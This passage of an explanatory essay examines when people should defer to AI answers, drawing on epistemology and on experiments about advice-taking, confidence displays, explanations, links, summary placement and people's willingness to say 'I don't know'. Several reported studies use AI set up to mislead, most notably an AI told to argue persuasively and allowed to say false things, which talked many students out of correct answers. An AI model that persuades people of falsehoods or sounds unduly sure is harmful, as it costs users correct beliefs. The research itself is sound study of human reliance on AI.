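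Lackey also raises an objection about outrageous claims. Suppose the summary told Joan that Peter was planning to attack her. She would reject it at once, because it clashes with the emails and with her years of working beside him. If the assistant's answer had replaced those reasons, it is hard to see what would make the claim seem absurd. Zagzebski replies with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. You trust your belief that the dose is excessive more than your judgment that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor stops being an authority for you. Lackey answers that comparing the two is already weighing, which seems right. But such weighing doesn't help much with ordinary errors, such as a mistaken report that Peter was mildly irritated, because they don't look absurd.

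When Joan and the assistant disagree, she could also conclude that she doesn't know what Peter meant. The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that Raz's argument overlooks this option of suspending judgment, which gives up the chance of a true belief but avoids a false one. Zagzebski replied that an authority can suspend judgment too, and one can follow it in that. This reply works better for a cautious doctor than for a chat assistant, because assistants rarely declined to answer in the BBC's tests. Someone who suspends judgment only when the AI does will hardly ever do so.

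Some philosophers take a middle position. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) argues that whether to treat experts as authorities or as advisers depends on the circumstances. The arithmetic supports the same conclusion for AI answers. Someone who has no relevant knowledge and no way to tell good answers from bad has nothing useful to weigh against the AI's answer. Joan is close to that position when she asks about the museum, but she knows a lot about Peter.

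### How weighing turns out in experiments

Whether people weigh advice more like Joan or more like Ruth is an empirical question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems it covered, the person saw the AI's input and made the final decision.

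On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, but beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better.

In one study, people judging fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. They were in Joan's position on the email threads and would have done better by copying the AI. With bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, although the AI alone was right only 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong about it. That may be why people judging the birds, who did what Ruth did, benefited from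 an AI less accurate than they were.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse, by 0.35, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with limited human checks, and the 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. Still, the two sets of papers hardly overlap and show the same pattern.

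The results support a narrower version of Raz's argument: when the AI is clearly better at a task, people who feel free to overrule it usually lose some accuracy by doing so. They don't show that people should usually hand over the decision. The baseline is whichever of the two, person or AI, turned out to be better, which a person often doesn't know beforehand, and picking the winner afterwards lets luck raise that baseline somewhat. The participants may also have had little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 review's studies and found that most neglected features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right.

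### Can an AI be an authority at all?

So far we have treated the assistant as a source with an error rate. Some philosophers think a source needs nothing more to be an authority. Zagzebski allows that even a satellite navigation system can be an authority for a driver, although a human authority also involves a relationship of trust.

Others think expertise requires understanding. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an AI cannot be an epistemic expert, however accurate its predictions, because it lacks understanding and the intellectual abilities that go with it. They hold that a person who has properly mastered an AI system can form a hybrid expert with it, and that this hybrid, rather than the AI alone, can deserve trust. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and denies that language models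 are the kind of thing that could deserve trust or fail to deserve it.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that a similar criticism misses the point of comparing AI with experts. They say the comparison is meant to show that an AI can be a source of authority, which does not require it to be an expert. They also suggest that AI may belong to two categories that people usually keep apart, scientific instruments and experts.

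Much of this dispute makes no difference to Joan's decision. It is reasonable to believe a thermometer over one's own sense of whether a child has a fever, even though the thermometer understands nothing. If the assistant is more accurate than Joan about tone, she has a reason to follow it whether or not it understands jokes. Understanding matters more when she has to guess how far its accuracy extends. A human expert who understands a subject will usually cope with a slightly unusual case and notice a very unusual one. An AI's good record on budget figures is weak evidence that it will interpret teasing correctly. Similarly, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) accepts a technology as a legitimate authority for a task only if people understand well enough what it can and cannot do.

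Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, turns such worries into a test. Lange grants that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects preemption for them, partly because they show so few signs of failure. A hesitant doctor gives patients a warning that a fluent answer does not. On Lange's view, a person should defer by default to an AI with a proven advantage, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

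- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The person has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Joan can answer these questions without knowing any error rates. The assistant has proved reliable on budget figures but not on Peter's sense of humour, and it has no information about the lunches, so two of the four conditions against deferring apply. Probably none of them applies to the museum's opening date. Lange adds that few current systems have the record and ongoing checks needed to count as authorities, but that some medical imaging systems come close.

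The last condition is the hardest to apply, because nearly everyone can think of something the AI didn't consider. Joan's fondness for Peter may help her recognize the jokes, or it may make her miss the anger. A person's own reason should count for more if it would have led to the right answer in earlier cases.

### What a person loses by deferring correctly

Now suppose the assistant was right and Peter had been angry for weeks. Joan accepts this without seeing it for herself. Her belief is true, but she still doesn't know what Peter is angry about. She can't tell whether an apology would help or which of her emails made things worse, and if Peter asks what she thinks is wrong, she can't answer.

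Lackey uses the term "isolated second-hand knowledge" for knowing something only because someone else said so, while knowing almost nothing else about it. In Lackey's example, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She has not seen the scans and is relying entirely on a brief word from a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct and Matilda knows it, but she can't explain it or answer the patient's questions, which an expert who gives a diagnosis should be able to do. Zagzebski, who defends deference, also accepts that people can acquire moral beliefs from an authority but cannot acquire moral understanding just by being told.

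Deferring is also risky because the source may later prove unreliable. Lackey warns that people who have relied completely on an authority will have stopped collecting their own evidence and will have little to fall back on. Lange similarly worries that professionals may lose the skill they need to notice an AI's mistakes. If Joan lets the assistant judge tone for a year, she may become worse at judging it herself, and so less able to tell when to overrule the assistant. Lange proposes that people keep weighing the AI's output with their own reasons, which preserves the skill but, as the hotel reviews showed, can reduce accuracy somewhat in the meantime.

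How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone who needs the year a museum opened loses almost nothing by trusting the AI. But Joan has to keep working with Peter, and other people may rely on what she says about him. If she tells their manager that Peter has been hostile, and the manager then reads the summary she relied on, the manager may mistake one judgment for two independent ones.

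## How do people decide whether to accept an AI answer?

Joan usually doesn't know how often she or the assistant is right about a given kind of question. In experiments, people in her position go by cues such as how sure the answer sounds, whether it comes with links, and how capable they feel. These cues help only if they appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

### How far people move toward advice

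Psychologists who study how people take advice from one another usually ask for a numerical estimate before and after the advice. They measure the advice's influence with the formula

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Joan guesses that a museum opened in 1990. Ruth, who knows the city about as well as Joan does, says 2010, and Joan settles on 1996. She moved 6 of the 20 years toward Ruth's date, so her weight on advice is 6/20, or 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored Ruth and 1 if she had adopted Ruth's date.

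Joan would usually do better to go halfway. If the museum opened in 2002, her guess was 12 years too early and Ruth's was 8 years too late. The halfway point, 2000, is off by only 2 years because the two errors partly cancel, while Joan's final answer is off by 6. If both had guessed too early, the errors wouldn't cancel, but the error at the halfway point would still be no larger than the average of their two errors. Researchers therefore use 0.5, which means going halfway, as the benchmark for advice from someone equally well informed.

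Most people move less than this. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a 2006 review put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3, and a later meta-analysis put it at 0.39. That meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), combined 129 datasets from about 17,300 people. The participants' age, gender and culture made no difference, but the experimenter's description of the adviser did. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice was good.

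Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. A thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, defends the habit. Participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but advisers outside it may mislead them, and being too trusting can do them great harm.

The same average weight can also come from different individual behavior. The average is 30% if ten people each move 30% of the way towards the adviser's answer, or if three adopt it fully and seven ignore it. Many questions people ask an AI have no answer in between, so the experiments below mostly count how often people switch to the AI's answer.

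### Do people treat an algorithm's advice differently?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the true weight. Half the participants read that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. On average, participants moved 30% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was attributed to people, and 45% when it was attributed to an algorithm.

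People also gave more weight to an algorithm when they forecast how popular songs would be and whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers, asked by Logg and colleagues to predict the result, expected the opposite. Researchers in their field had mostly discussed algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

Even so, a weight of 0.45 is below the benchmark for advice from one equally informed person, and the average of 415 guesses should get more than that. The preference was also weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

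Later work has found a preference for algorithms in some situations but not others. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reviews studies that found it when a task seemed objective, when the machine appeared to reason as people do, or when people had used similar systems before. *Who resists algorithmic advice?* reports on four studies with 2,450 people, in which those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more inclined to seek advice from AI than from a person, partly because they expected the AI to be more accurate.

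When judging written text, people can instead prefer human work. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed research abstracts to 69 readers with expertise in machine learning. The readers could not reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written, but they gave higher ratings to those they believed a human had written. An "AI" label can therefore make the same words more or less convincing. Because the label applies to every answer an assistant gives, it can't help people tell good answers from bad ones.

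### How sure the AI sounds

Stated confidence can vary from one answer to the next, so it could show people which answers to doubt. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice, marked with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, its confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven, the reverse was true, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

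When the AI's confidence was appropriate, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When it was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Much of the difference came from people rejecting correct advice because the AI seemed unsure. Fregosi and colleagues found that people who had been wrong rejected correct advice about half as often as they accepted it when the AI was highly confident, and about six times as often when it was not. The odds that people gave up a right answer for a wrong one rose from 0.14 at low confidence to 0.46 at high confidence, so even then people who had been right kept their answer more often than they gave it up.

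Participants rated confident advice as more useful whether or not it was right. On a four-point scale, they gave 2.48 to advice with high confidence and 1.87 to advice with low confidence. The gap between appropriate and reversed confidence was a fifth as large, at 2.21 against 2.09. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of these results.

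Real systems are more likely to be somewhat too sure or too unsure than to have their confidence backwards. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied this milder error with 126 people, who had to name the city in a photograph. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

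| Average confidence displayed | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed the problem. Most thought their AI's confidence was about right. This is understandable, because a gap of ten percentage points is hard to see in a short run of answers. Even someone who kept a perfect tally would need about 80 answers to clearly distinguish an accuracy of 70% from a claimed 80%.

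In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and showed them the correct answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognized the problem. But they lost trust in its answers, which were still right 70% of the time, and rejected more of the correct ones. Overall they did no better than people without this help. It would have been more sensible to read "80%" as 70% and keep using the answers.

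Chat assistants seldom state their confidence as a percentage, so people judge it from the wording. In the EBU test, the assistants rarely expressed uncertainty. If every answer sounds equally sure, readers cannot use tone to decide which ones to doubt.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

AI answers usually come with an explanation, and many now include links to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 people. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others with an explanation, three links, or both.

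| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave no explanation or links, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

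An explanation makes people more likely to accept whatever the AI tells them, which helps when the AI is usually right. If the rates in the table also held for an AI that was right 91% of the time, as Google's overviews were in the February test, people would be right about 63% of the time with the answer alone, 70% with links, 73% with an explanation and 75% with both. Links alone would give the best results only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

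But an explanation also makes people less likely to ask questions. When Theta was wrong and gave only an answer, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%. Their confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, even though they were wrong slightly more often.

Links helped most when people opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't open any, though careful people may simply have been more likely to click. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

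Some participants wrote that an answer with links seemed more credible, and 29 gave missing links as a reason for disagreeing with Theta. Theta's links were real and mostly accurate, but a reader who never opens a link can't assume the same of links elsewhere. In Oumi's February test, more than half of the correct overviews had links that didn't fully support them.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions put some people off, but with only three such explanations, the difference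 may partly reflect the particular questions.

### Do good reasons make advice more convincing?

A participant who doubts Theta's claim about Brazil can look it up. Whether Joan owes Peter an apology is harder to check, and the participant might give more weight to the assistant's reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how far people revise their views on everyday moral dilemmas after getting advice. In one study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice changed their views just as much.

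In a second study, people interacted with a real language model. Neither its past performance nor its perceived trustworthiness affected how persuasive it was. In a third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons did, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response individually and accept it if it seems good enough.

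Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations made Theta's answers more convincing. The results may differ because people can often think of their own reasons for a piece of moral advice, but can't recall the population of Brazil. Obvious faults made people more sceptical in both experiments, but a wrong answer may not contain one. If the assistant tells Joan that Peter is hostile because he used a semicolon, she will probably dismiss the claim. If it cites the museum remark, the reason will seem good enough whether or not Peter was joking.

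Ignoring an AI's past performance can also lead to mistakes. As the disagreement formula shows, its record on similar questions, if available, is among the best evidence a person could have. People may not agree on what counts as good performance in moral dilemmas, so the finding may not extend to questions with a clear right answer.

### What people read first

Search engines and shops often put an AI summary above the material it summarizes. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the seller's description and rated the product. Then they saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in one order or the other, and rated the product again after each. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make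 a positive and a negative version of each, and sometimes paired a positive summary with negative reviews or the reverse.

The summary shifted people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

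Negative summaries affected attitudes toward the product more than positive ones did, especially when shown before the reviews. In the study's statistical model, a negative summary shown first lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. This may be partly because people who have just read a seller's description already think well of the product, so their attitudes have less room to rise than to fall.

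Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but it shifted their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28%. So people can sincerely say they pay little attention to AI summaries and still be influenced by them.

Joan read the emails before the summary, which is the order in which summaries had the least influence in this experiment, but her summary was negative. Someone who pastes in a thread without opening it sees the summary first and may never check it against the emails.

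A larger experiment found smaller effects in web search. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasized either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary shifted their attitudes toward its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with those who saw none. Summaries at the top influenced attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

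People who generally trusted AI were more easily persuaded by whichever summary the researchers randomly assigned them. Summaries that emphasized benefits swayed them more, and so did summaries that emphasized harms on questions about intentions and policy. Summaries that emphasized benefits also had more influence on people who knew less about the issue.

This role for trust seems to conflict with the moral-dilemma study, where it made no difference how trustworthy people judged the model to be. But Xu, Dash and colleagues asked about trust in AI in general, while Landes and colleagues asked about the model that gave the advice. Someone searching an unfamiliar health topic may also have little besides general trust in AI to rely on, whereas most people already have views about everyday moral questions.

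### When the AI declines to answer

An assistant could help people decide by staying silent when it is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how silence affects people's use of later advice. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on all eight. The other group learned beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. The researchers compared how often the two groups accepted advice on the last two decisions, when both received it.

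The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the roughly 30% who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 38% in the group that always got advice and 53% in the group that sometimes didn't. Among everyone else, it was 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted it. When their own first choice was poor, both groups initially accepted the advice about equally often, at 57% to 61%. By the later decisions, acceptance had fallen to 41% in the group that always got advice, but was 67% in the other group.

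Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who consider themselves experts get tired of comparing every recommendation with their own judgment. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale). But in the analysis, this lower effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 points of extra acceptance, so most of the effect is unexplained.

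The program in this experiment skipped decisions at random, so the AI's silence was unrelated to its accuracy. All the advice it gave was also sound. The result therefore doesn't show whether occasional silence helps people tell good advice from bad. Occasional silence may make confident people more willing to accept both.

### How good people think they are

In the group that always got advice, the self-rated experts accepted it about half as often as everyone else, which would be sensible if they were much better at the task. But Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-rated skill predicted who would respond well when the AI gave no advice, while the accuracy of people's first answers did not.

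A related 2023 study by He and colleagues examined the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do poorly at a task overestimate how well they have done. In the study, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with an AI's help. Those who overestimated themselves relied on the AI less than others did and so missed some of its correct advice.

The researchers then tried a tutorial that showed people the right answers and explained their mistakes, which made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves did worse. He and colleagues suggest that these participants began to feel superior to the AI when they learned they were better than they had thought.

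People can misjudge both their own accuracy and the AI's and still choose well, because the choice depends on how the two compare. Suppose Joan is right about museum dates 70% of the time but thinks she is right 50% of the time. She also thinks an AI overview is right 60% of the time, when it is right 91% of the time. Her two mistakes cancel, so she follows the overview, which is the better choice. If someone corrects only her estimate of her own accuracy, she will start to overrule the overview.

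The effort people are willing to make affects which cues they use. They can tell at once that an answer sounds assured or comes with links, but opening the links roughly doubled the time people spent on Kim and colleagues' questions. Too much information can also discourage people from following advice. In a study described by He and colleagues, people followed an algorithm less when its past performance appeared as a series of numbers instead of a single average, apparently because the series was harder to take in. In their work on cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave found that people also differ in how much thought they give an answer.

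### Which cues track accuracy?

A contradiction in an explanation is a good sign that the answer is wrong, but most explanations for wrong answers don't contain one. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of its twelve for right answers did. Anyone who spotted a contradiction could therefore safely reject the answer. But nine of the 21 explanations without a contradiction were also for wrong answers, so finding no contradiction only reduced the chance of error from 50% to 43%.

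Reading a reliable source can also let people tell right answers from wrong ones. The presence of links alone is much less informative. Stated confidence is useful to the extent that the system is more confident when it is right, but users can seldom judge whether that is the case. An AI's silence would be useful under the same condition.

A reasonable-sounding explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a language model can write one for a wrong answer too. The summary's position on the page and whether it is positive or negative are even weaker evidence. The researchers in these experiments set both without regard to the truth, yet both changed people's opinions. General trust in AI also doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones, because it makes them more receptive to both.

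## How often do people give up a correct view for a wrong AI answer?

Someone who accepts a wrong AI answer might have made the same mistake alone. So to count the correct views that people give up, researchers must either record what people thought beforehand or compare them with similar people who had no AI. Experiments published in 2026 used both methods. They found that people lost from about a sixth to about three quarters of their correct answers, depending on the questions and on how the AI presented its answer.

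### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

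In the first study, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The puzzles it got wrong were chosen at random for each person.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they submitted the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

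The 79.8% makes the damage look larger than it was, because the chatbot's wrong answers were errors that many people make unaided, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. A better measure is the net drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, which is 14.3 percentage points, or about three in ten of the answers that would have been right.

For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people opened the chat on about 53 and submitted its wrong answer on about 42. But they gave only about 14 more wrong answers than they would have given alone, so roughly two thirds of the wrong answers they took from the chatbot probably replaced answers that would also have been wrong. Nobody can tell which people gave up a right answer, because participants didn't answer before they saw the chat.

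The loss was also uneven, because the chatbot could not mislead people who didn't open the chat. If all of the loss came from puzzles on which people opened it, their accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. When the chatbot was right, access to it raised accuracy by 25.2 points, correcting nearly half of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Some of this extra confidence was justified, since the chatbot was right about half the time and so helped people get about 51% of the puzzles right, five points more than the others. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, and it did not clearly fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. Both groups were far too confident, and the chatbot made this somewhat worse.

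### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second study, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one. About half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers after opening the chat (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it).

Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those with the time limit got 71.3% right when the chatbot was right, much better than people without the limit did alone. They got 12.1% right when the chatbot was wrong. Those without the limit got 80.0% and 20.4% right, respectively.

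The third study tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. It also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

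Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback together reduce cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But pay and feedback also made people better at the puzzles, so they had more correct answers that they could give up for a wrong AI answer.

| Group | Right when working alone | Right when the chatbot was wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
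| Study 1 | 45.8% | 31.5% | 31% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

The share of right answers lost was about the same in all three groups. The higher rejection rate may therefore mean mainly that more people could solve the puzzle and so see that the chatbot was wrong. These shares are rough because each participant in the third study solved only one puzzle alone. Still, people who worked harder ended up with more right answers, even when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

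### People who were sure of a correct answer

A person who has already settled on the right answer might be harder to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this by recording people's answers and confidence before giving them AI advice. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The students then received AI advice on five of the questions.

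The last of the five was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, averaging 95%. After a conversation of up to five minutes in which the AI argued for the wrong answer, 42% of the students gave up their correct answer. When the AI only stated the wrong answer without giving a reason, 17% did. The researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance.

These percentages measure how often people dropped a correct answer, which Shaw and Nave could only estimate from group averages. They also show how much the AI's arguments added. But Jones and colleagues told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake may not defend it as well. The students also earned nothing for accuracy. The researchers recorded their new answers right after the conversation, so we don't know how long the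 changes lasted.

The students' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. By the formula for disagreements, someone who knew this should have sided with any adviser they expected to be right more than 55% of the time. The students didn't know this error rate, but many of them had probably been sure of a wrong answer before, so their willingness to reconsider was more reasonable than it looks to someone who knows the correct answer.

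People were less likely to give up a correct answer when they were more confident in it. In a statistical model of the four experiments, a person with a correct answer had an 82% chance of giving it up if they were 50% confident, and a 60% chance if they were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference to whether people gave up a wrong answer.

### Who follows the wrong answers?

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so some may have trusted the chatbot more because they had just relied on it.

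People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed fewer wrong answers. For people who scored one standard deviation higher, the odds of following a wrong answer were about three quarters lower. This may not carry over to other subjects. People who are good at reasoning tests can solve more of these puzzles, so they are better able to see that the chatbot is wrong, but the same ability would help less with a question about the date of a treaty.

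People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, also did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the first study, this seems to have been partly because they opened the chat less. After opening it, they weren't clearly more likely than others to reject its advice in that study, but they were when Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies.

Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, even though they had answered more questions on those subjects correctly at the start. Few of them claimed advanced knowledge, so we can't tell from this result how a physicist would have done.

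### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

Joan can say that she doesn't know instead of choosing between her own answer and the AI's. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about films and could always decline to answer.

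The questions concerned small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details, so a language model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

The study used wrong AI answers because correct ones would have made the results hard to interpret. If people stop saying "I don't know" after getting a reliable answer, they have learned something. A wrong answer gives them no knowledge, so if they stop after getting one, the cause must be that they have an answer at all.

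In Study 1a, people could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. Study 1b replaced it with recorded answers from the same model. Study 2 added a confidence rating after each question. Half the participants in Study 2 also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. Study 3 dropped the confidence rating and added a reminder of the payment rule before every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results.

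| Study | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not measured | not measured |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not measured | not measured |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
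| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every study, people with AI almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave fewer correct answers. In the unpaid part of Study 2, the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Of this 34-point increase, 16 points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 18 from people who would have been right. People with AI therefore lost almost two thirds of the correct answers they would otherwise have given, about twice the share lost with Shaw and Nave's chatbot.

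The difference probably has two main causes. In the film study, people asked for the AI's answer on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, while Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. People can also check a puzzle's answer by working it out, but someone who vaguely remembers a red uniform has no similar way to check an AI's claim that it was blue.

In Study 2, the groups with AI were wrong most often and were also the most confident. When no payment was at stake, confidence ratings were 75.9 on a 100-point scale with AI and 29.6 without it. With payment, they were 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it.

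Payment made people ask for the AI's answer less often in Studies 2 and 3, and people with AI gave more correct answers when paid. Payment also made them slightly more willing to decline to answer in Studies 3 and 4, but they still declined much less often than people without AI. Under the payment rule, people with AI in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

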